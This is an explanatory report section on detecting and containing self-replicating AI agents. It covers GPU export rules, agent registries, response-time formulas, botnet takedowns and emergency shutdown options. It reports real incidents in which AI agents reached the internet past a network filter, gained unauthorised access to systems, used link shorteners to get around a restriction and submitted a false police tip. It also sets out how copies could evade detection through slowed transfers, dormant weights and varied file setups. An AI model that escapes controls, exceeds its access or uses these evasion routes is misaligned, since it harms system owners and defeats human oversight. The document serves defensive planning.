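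The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires data centres to have a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres therefore have to know who owns their large customers.

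Checking only customers who rent significant amounts of compute would do little against a self-replicating agent. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs one GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour and is unlikely to count as significant. To catch individual copies, providers would have to check even their smallest customers, and the cost would be hard to justify because a $2 check would at least double the price of a one-hour rental. Providers could reduce the cost by checking each customer only once, but an agent that later took over the account would then avoid the check.

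Identity checks also leave many more companies holding copies of people's documents, which thieves can steal. They have one advantage for customers, because a provider that knows who its users are can act against fewer of them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, a company in its position without reliable records of users' nationalities could have obeyed only by cutting off everyone. But many people would object to giving their nationality to every AI service they use.

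Evasion may be the most serious problem. An agent with a stolen account has already passed the check, and a person who releases an agent on purpose can rent machines through a front company or choose a provider that doesn't run one. Air and colleagues rented the four machines for their replication chain from three providers. A self-replicating agent could likewise keep only a few copies with each provider, so that no provider would see anything unusual.

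### Registering agents and their copies

Registration would identify the agent as well as the customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal registry that ties every AI agent to an identified person or company responsible for it. Software would check the agent's actions against legal terms while the agent worked, and withdrawing its registration would end its authority to act. The paper's definition of an agent includes any copies the agent makes of itself.

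The proposal depends on banks, cloud companies and other services refusing unregistered agents. An agent could still copy itself, but the copy would need its own registration to rent a machine or make a payment. If the copy could reuse the original's credentials, services might not be able to tell the two agents apart. The registry would need a way to tie each registration to one running agent.

A valid registration wouldn't prove that an agent was behaving as its owner intended. Someone who hijacked a registered agent could act under its registration, much as TanStack's attackers published malware with valid provenance attestations. But investigators would at least know whom to contact, and withdrawing the registration could shut the agent out of every participating service at once.

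Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. They also think most organisations already have staff using AI agents without approval, so many harmless agents would be unregistered too. Services would disrupt a lot of ordinary work if they refused all unregistered agents, but if they made exceptions, a self-replicating agent could try to qualify for one. The registry would also need protection, because its records of what each agent did and for whom would reveal a lot about people's private business.

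### How quickly must someone stop each copy?

The formula R = b × D, which gave a deadline for stopping registry worms, also gives one for agents. Here b is the number of replication attempts a copy makes per hour times the share that succeed, and D is the average time from a copy's start until someone stops it. With one attempt an hour and the 33% success rate that Air and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 (excluding refusals), b is 0.33, so defenders must stop copies within about three hours on average to keep R below 1. At ten attempts an hour, they have about 18 minutes.

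| Success rate | Deadline at one attempt an hour | Deadline at ten attempts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third copying step) | About 16 hours | About 1½ hours |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4) | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | About 75 minutes | About 7 minutes |

One attempt an hour is close to the pace of the four-machine chain. Ten an hour would be difficult for an agent that had to send its weights each time. But an agent that uses a hosted model has to copy only its harness, which is far smaller. It also doesn't have to install a model, the step at which many of the test runs failed. The deadline for stopping it could therefore be shorter than the table suggests.

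On the other hand, the calculation assumes that every attempt has a vulnerable machine to attack, as it did in the laboratory. If only one attempt in ten found such a machine, the three-hour deadline would become 30 hours. The calculation also assumes that copies keep working at the same pace and never run out of targets.

The deadlines apply when defenders have to stop copies one at a time. If every copy depends on the same vendor and the vendor can recognise them all, it can stop them together, however many there are. With b at 0.33 and nobody intervening, the average number of copies after T hours is:

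e^(0.33 × T)

One agent would become about 50 after 12 hours and nearly 3,000 after a day. A vendor that took 12 hours to react would miss the three-hour deadline but could still end the outbreak by cutting off all 50. By then, the copies would have broken into about 50 machines, and some might have found another model to use.

### OpenAI's alert and the failed stop

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 provides real response times, although the agent did not copy itself. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent was training in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agent found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

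OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Most of the delay came after detection. The same was true of ChainDrop, which StepSecurity's software flagged about an hour before npm began removing packages.

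A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set targets for such cases. The company's monitoring was supposed to produce an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September the alert came well within the target, but stopping the run took about five times as long as the rule for the most serious alerts allowed.

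By default, OpenAI pauses the work unless someone clears the alert, whereas npm removes malware only after a person confirms it. The difference is reasonable because a false alarm interrupts OpenAI's own research, while at npm it interrupts someone else's release. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, which is a substantial amount for a company that wants to monitor every customer's agents as well as its own.

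OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now runs training without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet.

### A 35-second halt

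OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to its *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions.

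If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent couldn't keep running by disabling it. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which made up nearly all of the delay in September.

The table applies the 33% success rate to OpenAI's response times, as if the agent had been copying itself.

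| Response | Time until the model stops | R at one attempt an hour | R at ten attempts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on 20 September | About 2 hours 42 minutes | 0.9 | 9 |
| OpenAI's August targets, using all the time allowed | 1 hour after the monitoring finds something | At least 0.3 | At least 3.3 |
| The September alert, with an immediate decision and a 35-second halt | About 16 minutes | 0.09 | 0.9 |

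Even the slow response in September would have been just fast enough to contain an agent making one attempt an hour. Only the fastest response brings R below 1 for an agent making ten attempts an hour, and only barely.

Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's frontier models. Customers' agents run on a separate service, where 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI already has ways to take models offline. Several US politicians want the law to require a switch for doing this. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or stopped, while Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to the companies. A California executive order from September tells officials to promote a switch and check regularly that it works.

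According to Stan, experts doubt that an off switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres designed to keep working when parts of them fail. A company may not control all of those data centres. Control Room suggests that software that checks permission at every request could address the first problem, because it can stop a job without shutting down any data centre. It works only on computers that run the check, so it would not stop a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

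### Actions that went unnoticed for months

At Anthropic, the delay came before anyone raised an alarm. In one case from its October report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website, as described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

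The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, though the two dates are 81 days apart, about 650 times the three-hour deadline. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a single form on a public website is much less conspicuous than an agent breaking into one machine after another. But an agent's first copy might also look like one unremarkable action.

Anthropic grouped the October cases into four kinds, based on what Claude had done: exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, or used the link-shortening services. Some cases involved US government websites. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

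An earlier case took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model did, had missed a group of tests with internet access.

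Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. A model vendor can therefore have a complete record of an agent's actions and still miss a serious incident for months, because such incidents are too rare in its data to find without a deliberate search.

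Anthropic has since added a faster check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into harmless and suspicious. It checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, so D is close to zero for every escape attempt it detects. The classifier would probably have missed the false police tip, because that task was supposed to use the web.

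These delays come from companies watching their own models on their own computers, with full records of what the models did, so they aren't typical of computer intrusions in general. When an outside agent takes over a company's machine, the company usually knows much less, because it has only its own logs. Those might show a login with a valid password and some new files.

### Sharing incidents between providers

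According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed its own security tests in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach just over a week earlier. The review found three of the four incidents. Anthropic discovered the unsearched transcripts that contained the fourth while preparing records for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Both companies have been slower to inform the organisations affected. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, and TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. If the agent had been spreading, other providers would have lost months they could have spent looking for copies on their own machines.

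Providers could share a digital fingerprint of the agent's harness, as registries can for known malware, and this would work if every copy carried the same harness. If the agent rewrote its harness, providers would have to identify it by other details, such as the accounts and payment cards it used, the internet addresses it connected from and the keys it had stolen. Most of these details are information about customers, some of them victims, so providers need to agree in advance on what they may share and with whom.

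Public reports are a poor substitute for private sharing between providers. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. Providers could exchange those details privately, but they would have to include smaller cloud companies, because an agent shut out by the largest providers would probably try the smaller ones next.

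## Which assumptions fail if an AI agent carries everything it needs?

An agent that brings its own model to each machine it takes over doesn't need a model vendor or a cloud account. In the Palisade experiments, Air and colleagues found that a copy of such an agent didn't need any other machine once its files had arrived. It still needs a GPU, electricity and a network connection, but the owner of the hijacked machine unknowingly supplies all three.

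npm's response to the registry worms relied on six assumptions. Copies pass through one chokepoint, look alike, and spread with one kind of credential. The worm doesn't adapt to the response, its speed makes it visible, and the owner of the chokepoint can act alone. The worms already strained these assumptions, and an agent would strain them more. But an agent also needs scarce hardware and has to move far more data than a worm of 0.7 megabytes.

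### No registry in the middle

The registry worms also reached beyond npm. ChainDrop left start-up hooks in GitHub repositories, and the November 2025 worm reached Open VSX and Maven Central. But npm distributed most of the copies and could stop distributing them.

A self-contained agent does not depend on a central registry like npm to spread. If it runs an open-weight model, it has the weights on disk and can send them straight to its target, so it could still spread if Hugging Face refused to supply them. Internet providers could block the agent's traffic if they recognised it, but the simulations of Code Red showed that a fast worm can spread through whatever gaps they leave.

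Closing one route may not be enough. Suppose each infected laptop infects an average of 0.5 other laptops and 0.6 servers, and each infected server infects an average of 0.5 other servers and 0.6 laptops. Each infection then causes an average of 1.1 more, which is above the 1 needed to sustain an outbreak, even though neither group could sustain one alone at 0.5.

Matsuoka calculates such an example for AI agents that infect one another, using assumed numbers. R is below 1 within each of the two groups but 1.092 for the whole network. Isolating the agents and controlling what they can store lowers R to 0.381. Packages and source code repositories could form two such groups for a registry worm, so npm might see package-to-package infections falling while the whole outbreak was still growing. In the laptop example, blocking infections between the two groups would lower R to 0.5, so defenders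 would not have to stop every infection within them.

### The same weights, set up differently

ChainDrop's copies shared one main file, but Miasma's did not, so the registry worms had already weakened this assumption.

An agent's copies can differ from one another even when the agent isn't trying to disguise them. Air and colleagues report that their agents transferred the weights in four ways and gave the copies different folders, start-up scripts and settings. A scanner that looked for one arrangement of files would have missed many of the copies.

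The weights themselves are easier to recognise, because a copy of Qwen3.5-122B contains the same 119 gigabytes of numbers as the original. However, so does every legitimate user's download. The file would be suspicious on an accountant's computer, but the agent needs a machine like a research group's GPU server, where the file would be weak evidence of an infection. The agent could also change the file's fingerprint by compressing the weights or training them slightly further.

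Outsiders also have fewer chances to inspect the agents' files, because only the owner of a private server can examine its disk. Several of the agents' transfer methods encrypt data in transit, so someone watching the network would see a large transfer but not its contents.

### More than one kind of key

The registry worms could publish with stored tokens or through hijacked pipelines, but npm can still expect to prevent much of their automatic spread by restricting one kind of token.

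An agent can use any weakness that gives it control of a machine. The Palisade targets had four kinds of weakness, and the agents had to work out which one they faced. They usually found login details on the website and used them to enter the server, but one weakness also let them run commands directly. In tests of that weakness, the agents gained full control of 107 of 114 targets but used the stolen login on only 90, so changing the password would not have kept them out of at least 17.

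Ordinary security work still helps. Fixing the one weakness in each Palisade target would have stopped the agent. Repairing half of the vulnerable machines would halve the rate of new infections, as with Code Red.

Defenders can also concentrate on servers with GPUs that can run the agent's model. The agent can't install its model anywhere else, and few servers reachable from the internet have a suitable GPU. Protecting those servers would limit the number of complete copies, even if the agent could still put its harness on weaker machines. This advantage will shrink as capable models need less hardware.

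### Does the agent adapt to the response?

The people behind the registry worms adapted quickly. ChainDrop's operator changed servers on the day of the outbreak, and some versions of the worm were built to respond destructively if a victim revoked a token. The copies, however, could only follow their instructions. If npm rejected a token, a copy could try another one, but it could not invent a new way to publish.

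An agent could read the error message, work out that someone had cut off its access and look for another way in. The laboratory agents adapted to unfamiliar targets, but nobody was defending those targets, so the experiments don't show how well an agent would cope with a defender who kept closing its routes. Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around a restriction is closer to that situation, though the restriction was fixed and nobody was trying to catch Claude.

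Defenders can also make mistakes if they plan from a single snapshot of a network. Takashita simulated a network of 16,384 machines whose connections changed on a repeating schedule. Over the whole cycle, 8,192 links joined the two halves of the network, but at 93% of moments none was active. A defender who blocked only the links visible between the halves at one of those moments would have blocked nothing.

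That network was designed to change quickly. Takashita compared monthly records of connections between internet networks from 2024 to 2026. After allowing for growth, two years of records contained only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many relevant links as a single one. Outdated maps are therefore a much smaller problem on the internet, unless an agent creates and drops its own connections.

An agent's flexibility also makes it less reliable than a worm. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 runs in the second copying step, but it refused 327 of 421 in the third. Only six runs (1.4%) in the third step produced a working copy. Someone who released the agent on purpose could train the refusals out first, but if an agent spread on its own initiative, its copies might refuse to continue.

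Defenders also have AI, but the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reports that Anthropic tested AI monitors on 40 specially designed attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face.

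OpenAI's monitor reads what a model writes as it reasons. The owner of a hijacked server might not know that a model is running there, let alone have a monitor for it. Such an owner has to rely on signs such as unexpected logins, new programs and unusual network traffic.

### Large files, busy GPUs and slow spread

A registry worm that published rarely would already be harder to notice than ChainDrop, and an agent doesn't have to publish at all.

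The agent does leave other traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started model software and scans for other machines. They add that companies working with AI move and start models all the time, so the first three signs may look routine.

An agent could make the transfer less obvious by slowing it down. Spread over a week, 119 gigabytes would need only about 1.6 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream. But each generation would then last more than a week, giving defenders more time to find the copies.

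Hiding the use of a GPU is harder. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, and their owner would notice if there was no memory left for other work. Two H100s rent for $120 to $192 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give, so many owners have a reason to check who is using them. An agent might last longer on an idle machine or one whose owner keeps poor records.

The tests so far give little idea of how long real owners would take to notice a copy. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at ten days. If a copy made one attempt an hour for ten days and a third of its attempts succeeded, R would be about 80, even if someone stopped the copy immediately after detecting it.

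That result assumes every attempt has a suitable target. If only one in 100 did, R would be 0.8 and the outbreak would shrink. The supply of vulnerable GPU servers could therefore matter as much as the speed of detection.

An agent that makes one attempt a day instead of one an hour has to remain undetected 24 times as long to keep the same R.

A copy can also wait without running. Weights stored on a disk use no GPU time and produce no network traffic, so they are easy to overlook. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI system under attack could leave dormant copies on many devices and return when defenders relax their restrictions. Something still has to start those copies, such as a scheduled program or another infected machine, and defenders can search for that too.

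### Could a hidden population pay its own way?

An agent that can earn enough money can rent hardware instead of stealing it. The testing organisation METR developed this idea into its rogue replication threat model, published in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

The idea goes back to METR's earlier work on "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined this as including the ability to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on more computing power. The definition did not require an agent to steal its own weights, because METR wanted to estimate the danger if a model had already leaked. METR argued that many copies could make even simple kinds of harm serious.

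A self-funding agent could spread without leaving hacked servers behind, because it could rent machines from several providers under different names. Each provider would see a small customer who paid on time. Closing one account would stop only the copies that used it.

The growth of such a population would depend on its income. Suppose each copy rents a GPU for $1.50 an hour, or $1,080 for a 30-day month, and earns twice that amount. At the end of the month, it can pay the next month's rent for itself and one new copy. Starting from one copy, the population would double every month and reach 4,096 after a year. If each copy earned less than its rent, the population would shrink unless it found free hardware.

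An agent that covered its own costs would probably spread much more slowly than ChainDrop, which doubled in about an hour. Together, the 4,096 copies would need to earn about $8.8 million a month. Some of the customers or victims who supplied that money would probably complain, and investigators could trace their payments.

Critics of the threat model similarly argue that a larger population of agents is easier to find and shut down. They accept that crime is hard to prevent but think it would be fairly easy to stop the proceeds from being spent on computing power. Others reply that authorities could limit the size of such a population but would struggle to find every copy. Both views could be right, since checks on payments could keep the number of copies low without ending the outbreak, much as blocking most routes can slow a worm.

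METR has since broadened its work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI across the industry. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a later investigation into whether AI models could start unauthorised copies inside the companies that build them. An agent there would not have to earn money or search for GPUs, because the company already has plenty. But the company would own all the machines and could shut them down without asking anyone.

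Hardware could also become a chokepoint outside those companies. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute in Washington, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could refuse to renew them for chips that an agent had taken over. Countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate, and designers would have to protect the licensing system against tampering. The proposal would do little about chips already in use or about small models on household devices.

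### What Conficker and botnet takedowns achieved

An agent's copies may be on machines owned by hundreds of strangers in different countries. Unlike npm's publishers, these owners have not agreed to let anyone else remove malicious code. Registry worms raised this problem on a smaller scale, because npm could not remove them from developers' laptops.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day its copies generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions, so the operators had to register only one to take control. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and ICANN, which coordinates internet names, announced a joint effort to register or block the addresses first, which became known as the Conficker Working Group.

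The operators answered with a version that could generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 national and other domains. Within weeks, the group got the organisations behind those domains to cooperate and largely kept the operators from using the addresses. But the new version could also pass instructions directly between infected computers. Many machines stayed infected for years because only their owners could clean them.

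Courts can require companies to cooperate. In February 2010, Microsoft obtained a US court order against Waledac, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Under the order, the company that manages .com addresses disconnected 277 of them within days. As with Conficker, this cut the operators off from infected machines but did not remove the malware.

The operation against the Emotet botnet went further. In January 2021, about two and a half years after German investigators opened their case, authorities in eight countries took over its servers. They then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a program that removed the malware in April. Emotet returned that November, so the operation kept it down for about ten months.

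Companies and governments can work together across borders, as these operations show, and can sometimes clean machines they do not own, as in the Emotet case. But all three operations exploited how the malware received its instructions. A self-contained agent needs no control server, so there might be no address to block and no update system to take over. Containment would be easier if the agent's copies coordinated through a shared service or accepted commands from one another.

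### From closing an account to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI system in the United States.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the company using it | It hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or a cloud company | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
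| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control; a court order takes time |
| Force others to disconnect the data centre | Internet providers, exchange points and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
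| Cut the electricity | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

A self-contained agent has already escaped the third step, so defenders have to deal with whoever controls each building or connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. They see the courts as the realistic route if a company refuses to act. In two recent events, backup systems kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

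Cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known hardware. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a company adapts an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities while feeding the company false logs, and the developer of the underlying model has no technical control over it.

The measure would be much weaker against a spreading agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could run in many more places, which are smaller and harder to find. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. At the pace of the Palisade experiments, an agent could install a copy elsewhere in 30 to 60 minutes.

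### RAND's last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the government. Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, considered only measures that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, and left out local ones such as cutting power to a data centre.

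| Option | What it might do to the AI | Damage or danger | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the ground | Destroy or disrupt the electronics it uses | Loss of power, communications and computers; possible nuclear war | Buildings shield equipment, and global use could take hundreds of explosions |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Disruption to finance, infrastructure, public safety and the military | The internet has many owners and alternative routes |
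| Self-copying programs that use up computing power | Leave it with too little to run on | The programs could be hard to stop afterwards | The AI might adapt faster and remove them |
| An AI that hunts the rogue AI | Find and delete its copies | People could lose control of the hunter as well | Limits that keep it safe could make it too weak |

High-altitude nuclear explosions produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-clad building without windows could weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

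An internet shutdown would cause less physical destruction, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could make it complete. One method is to disable the 13 root servers, which help computers translate website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the answers expired. People would struggle to use the internet, but an AI could continue if it had stored the addresses it needed.

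Another method is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic. That would affect far more of the internet, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables would slow traffic further, but it would not close every private or satellite link. All of these methods would leave existing copies of the agent in place, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

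Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising option, though they are still speculative. An AI used to hunt the rogue AI would have an important advantage, because its owners could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to take over machines one at a time. But the hunter would have to break into other people's computers and spread between them, so a mistake could create a second outbreak.

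The assessment concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation is especially important. A smaller outbreak could still be stopped. If an agent were running on only a few dozen GPU servers, defenders would have time to contact the owners, repair the weaknesses and delete the copies without harming everyone else.

### Emergency plans without an agreed trigger

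Someone has to decide when an outbreak is serious enough for emergency action. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold in AI companies' safety plans. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs, and that companies practise their response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

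A threshold based on damage would probably come too late for a self-replicating agent. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. An agent could make thousands of copies of itself before it did harm on that scale. A threshold based on spread, such as confirmed copies on machines with different owners, would let responders act while closing accounts and cleaning servers might still be enough.

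Gruetzemacher recommends different plans for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, companies and governments would install automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against a hostile system, officials would choose from increasingly severe measures, starting with closer monitoring and isolation. At the most severe level, they would shut down power or production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction.

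The same framework distinguishes containing an AI from removing it. If officials reconnected a network while copies remained, the outbreak could start again. Victims of the registry worms faced the same problem on a small scale if they replaced their tokens before cleaning their machines. Gruetzemacher also wants governments to prepare food, medicine and electricity supplies for a shutdown, because officials would be more willing to order one if they knew people could cope.

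Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are also drawing up contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI. These plans would be most useful for systems the companies still control or whose weights they recognise. If an agent were built on another developer's open-weight model, there might be no company that considered itself responsible for it.

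Governments might also disagree about who had launched an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that establishing who or what was behind it would be essential to the international response. If officials mistook a rogue agent for a foreign government's weapon, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed to remove it.

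Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis and set up private channels between officials and between technical experts. The agreements could settle what evidence countries would share about a spreading agent and whether one country's investigators could delete it from machines in another.
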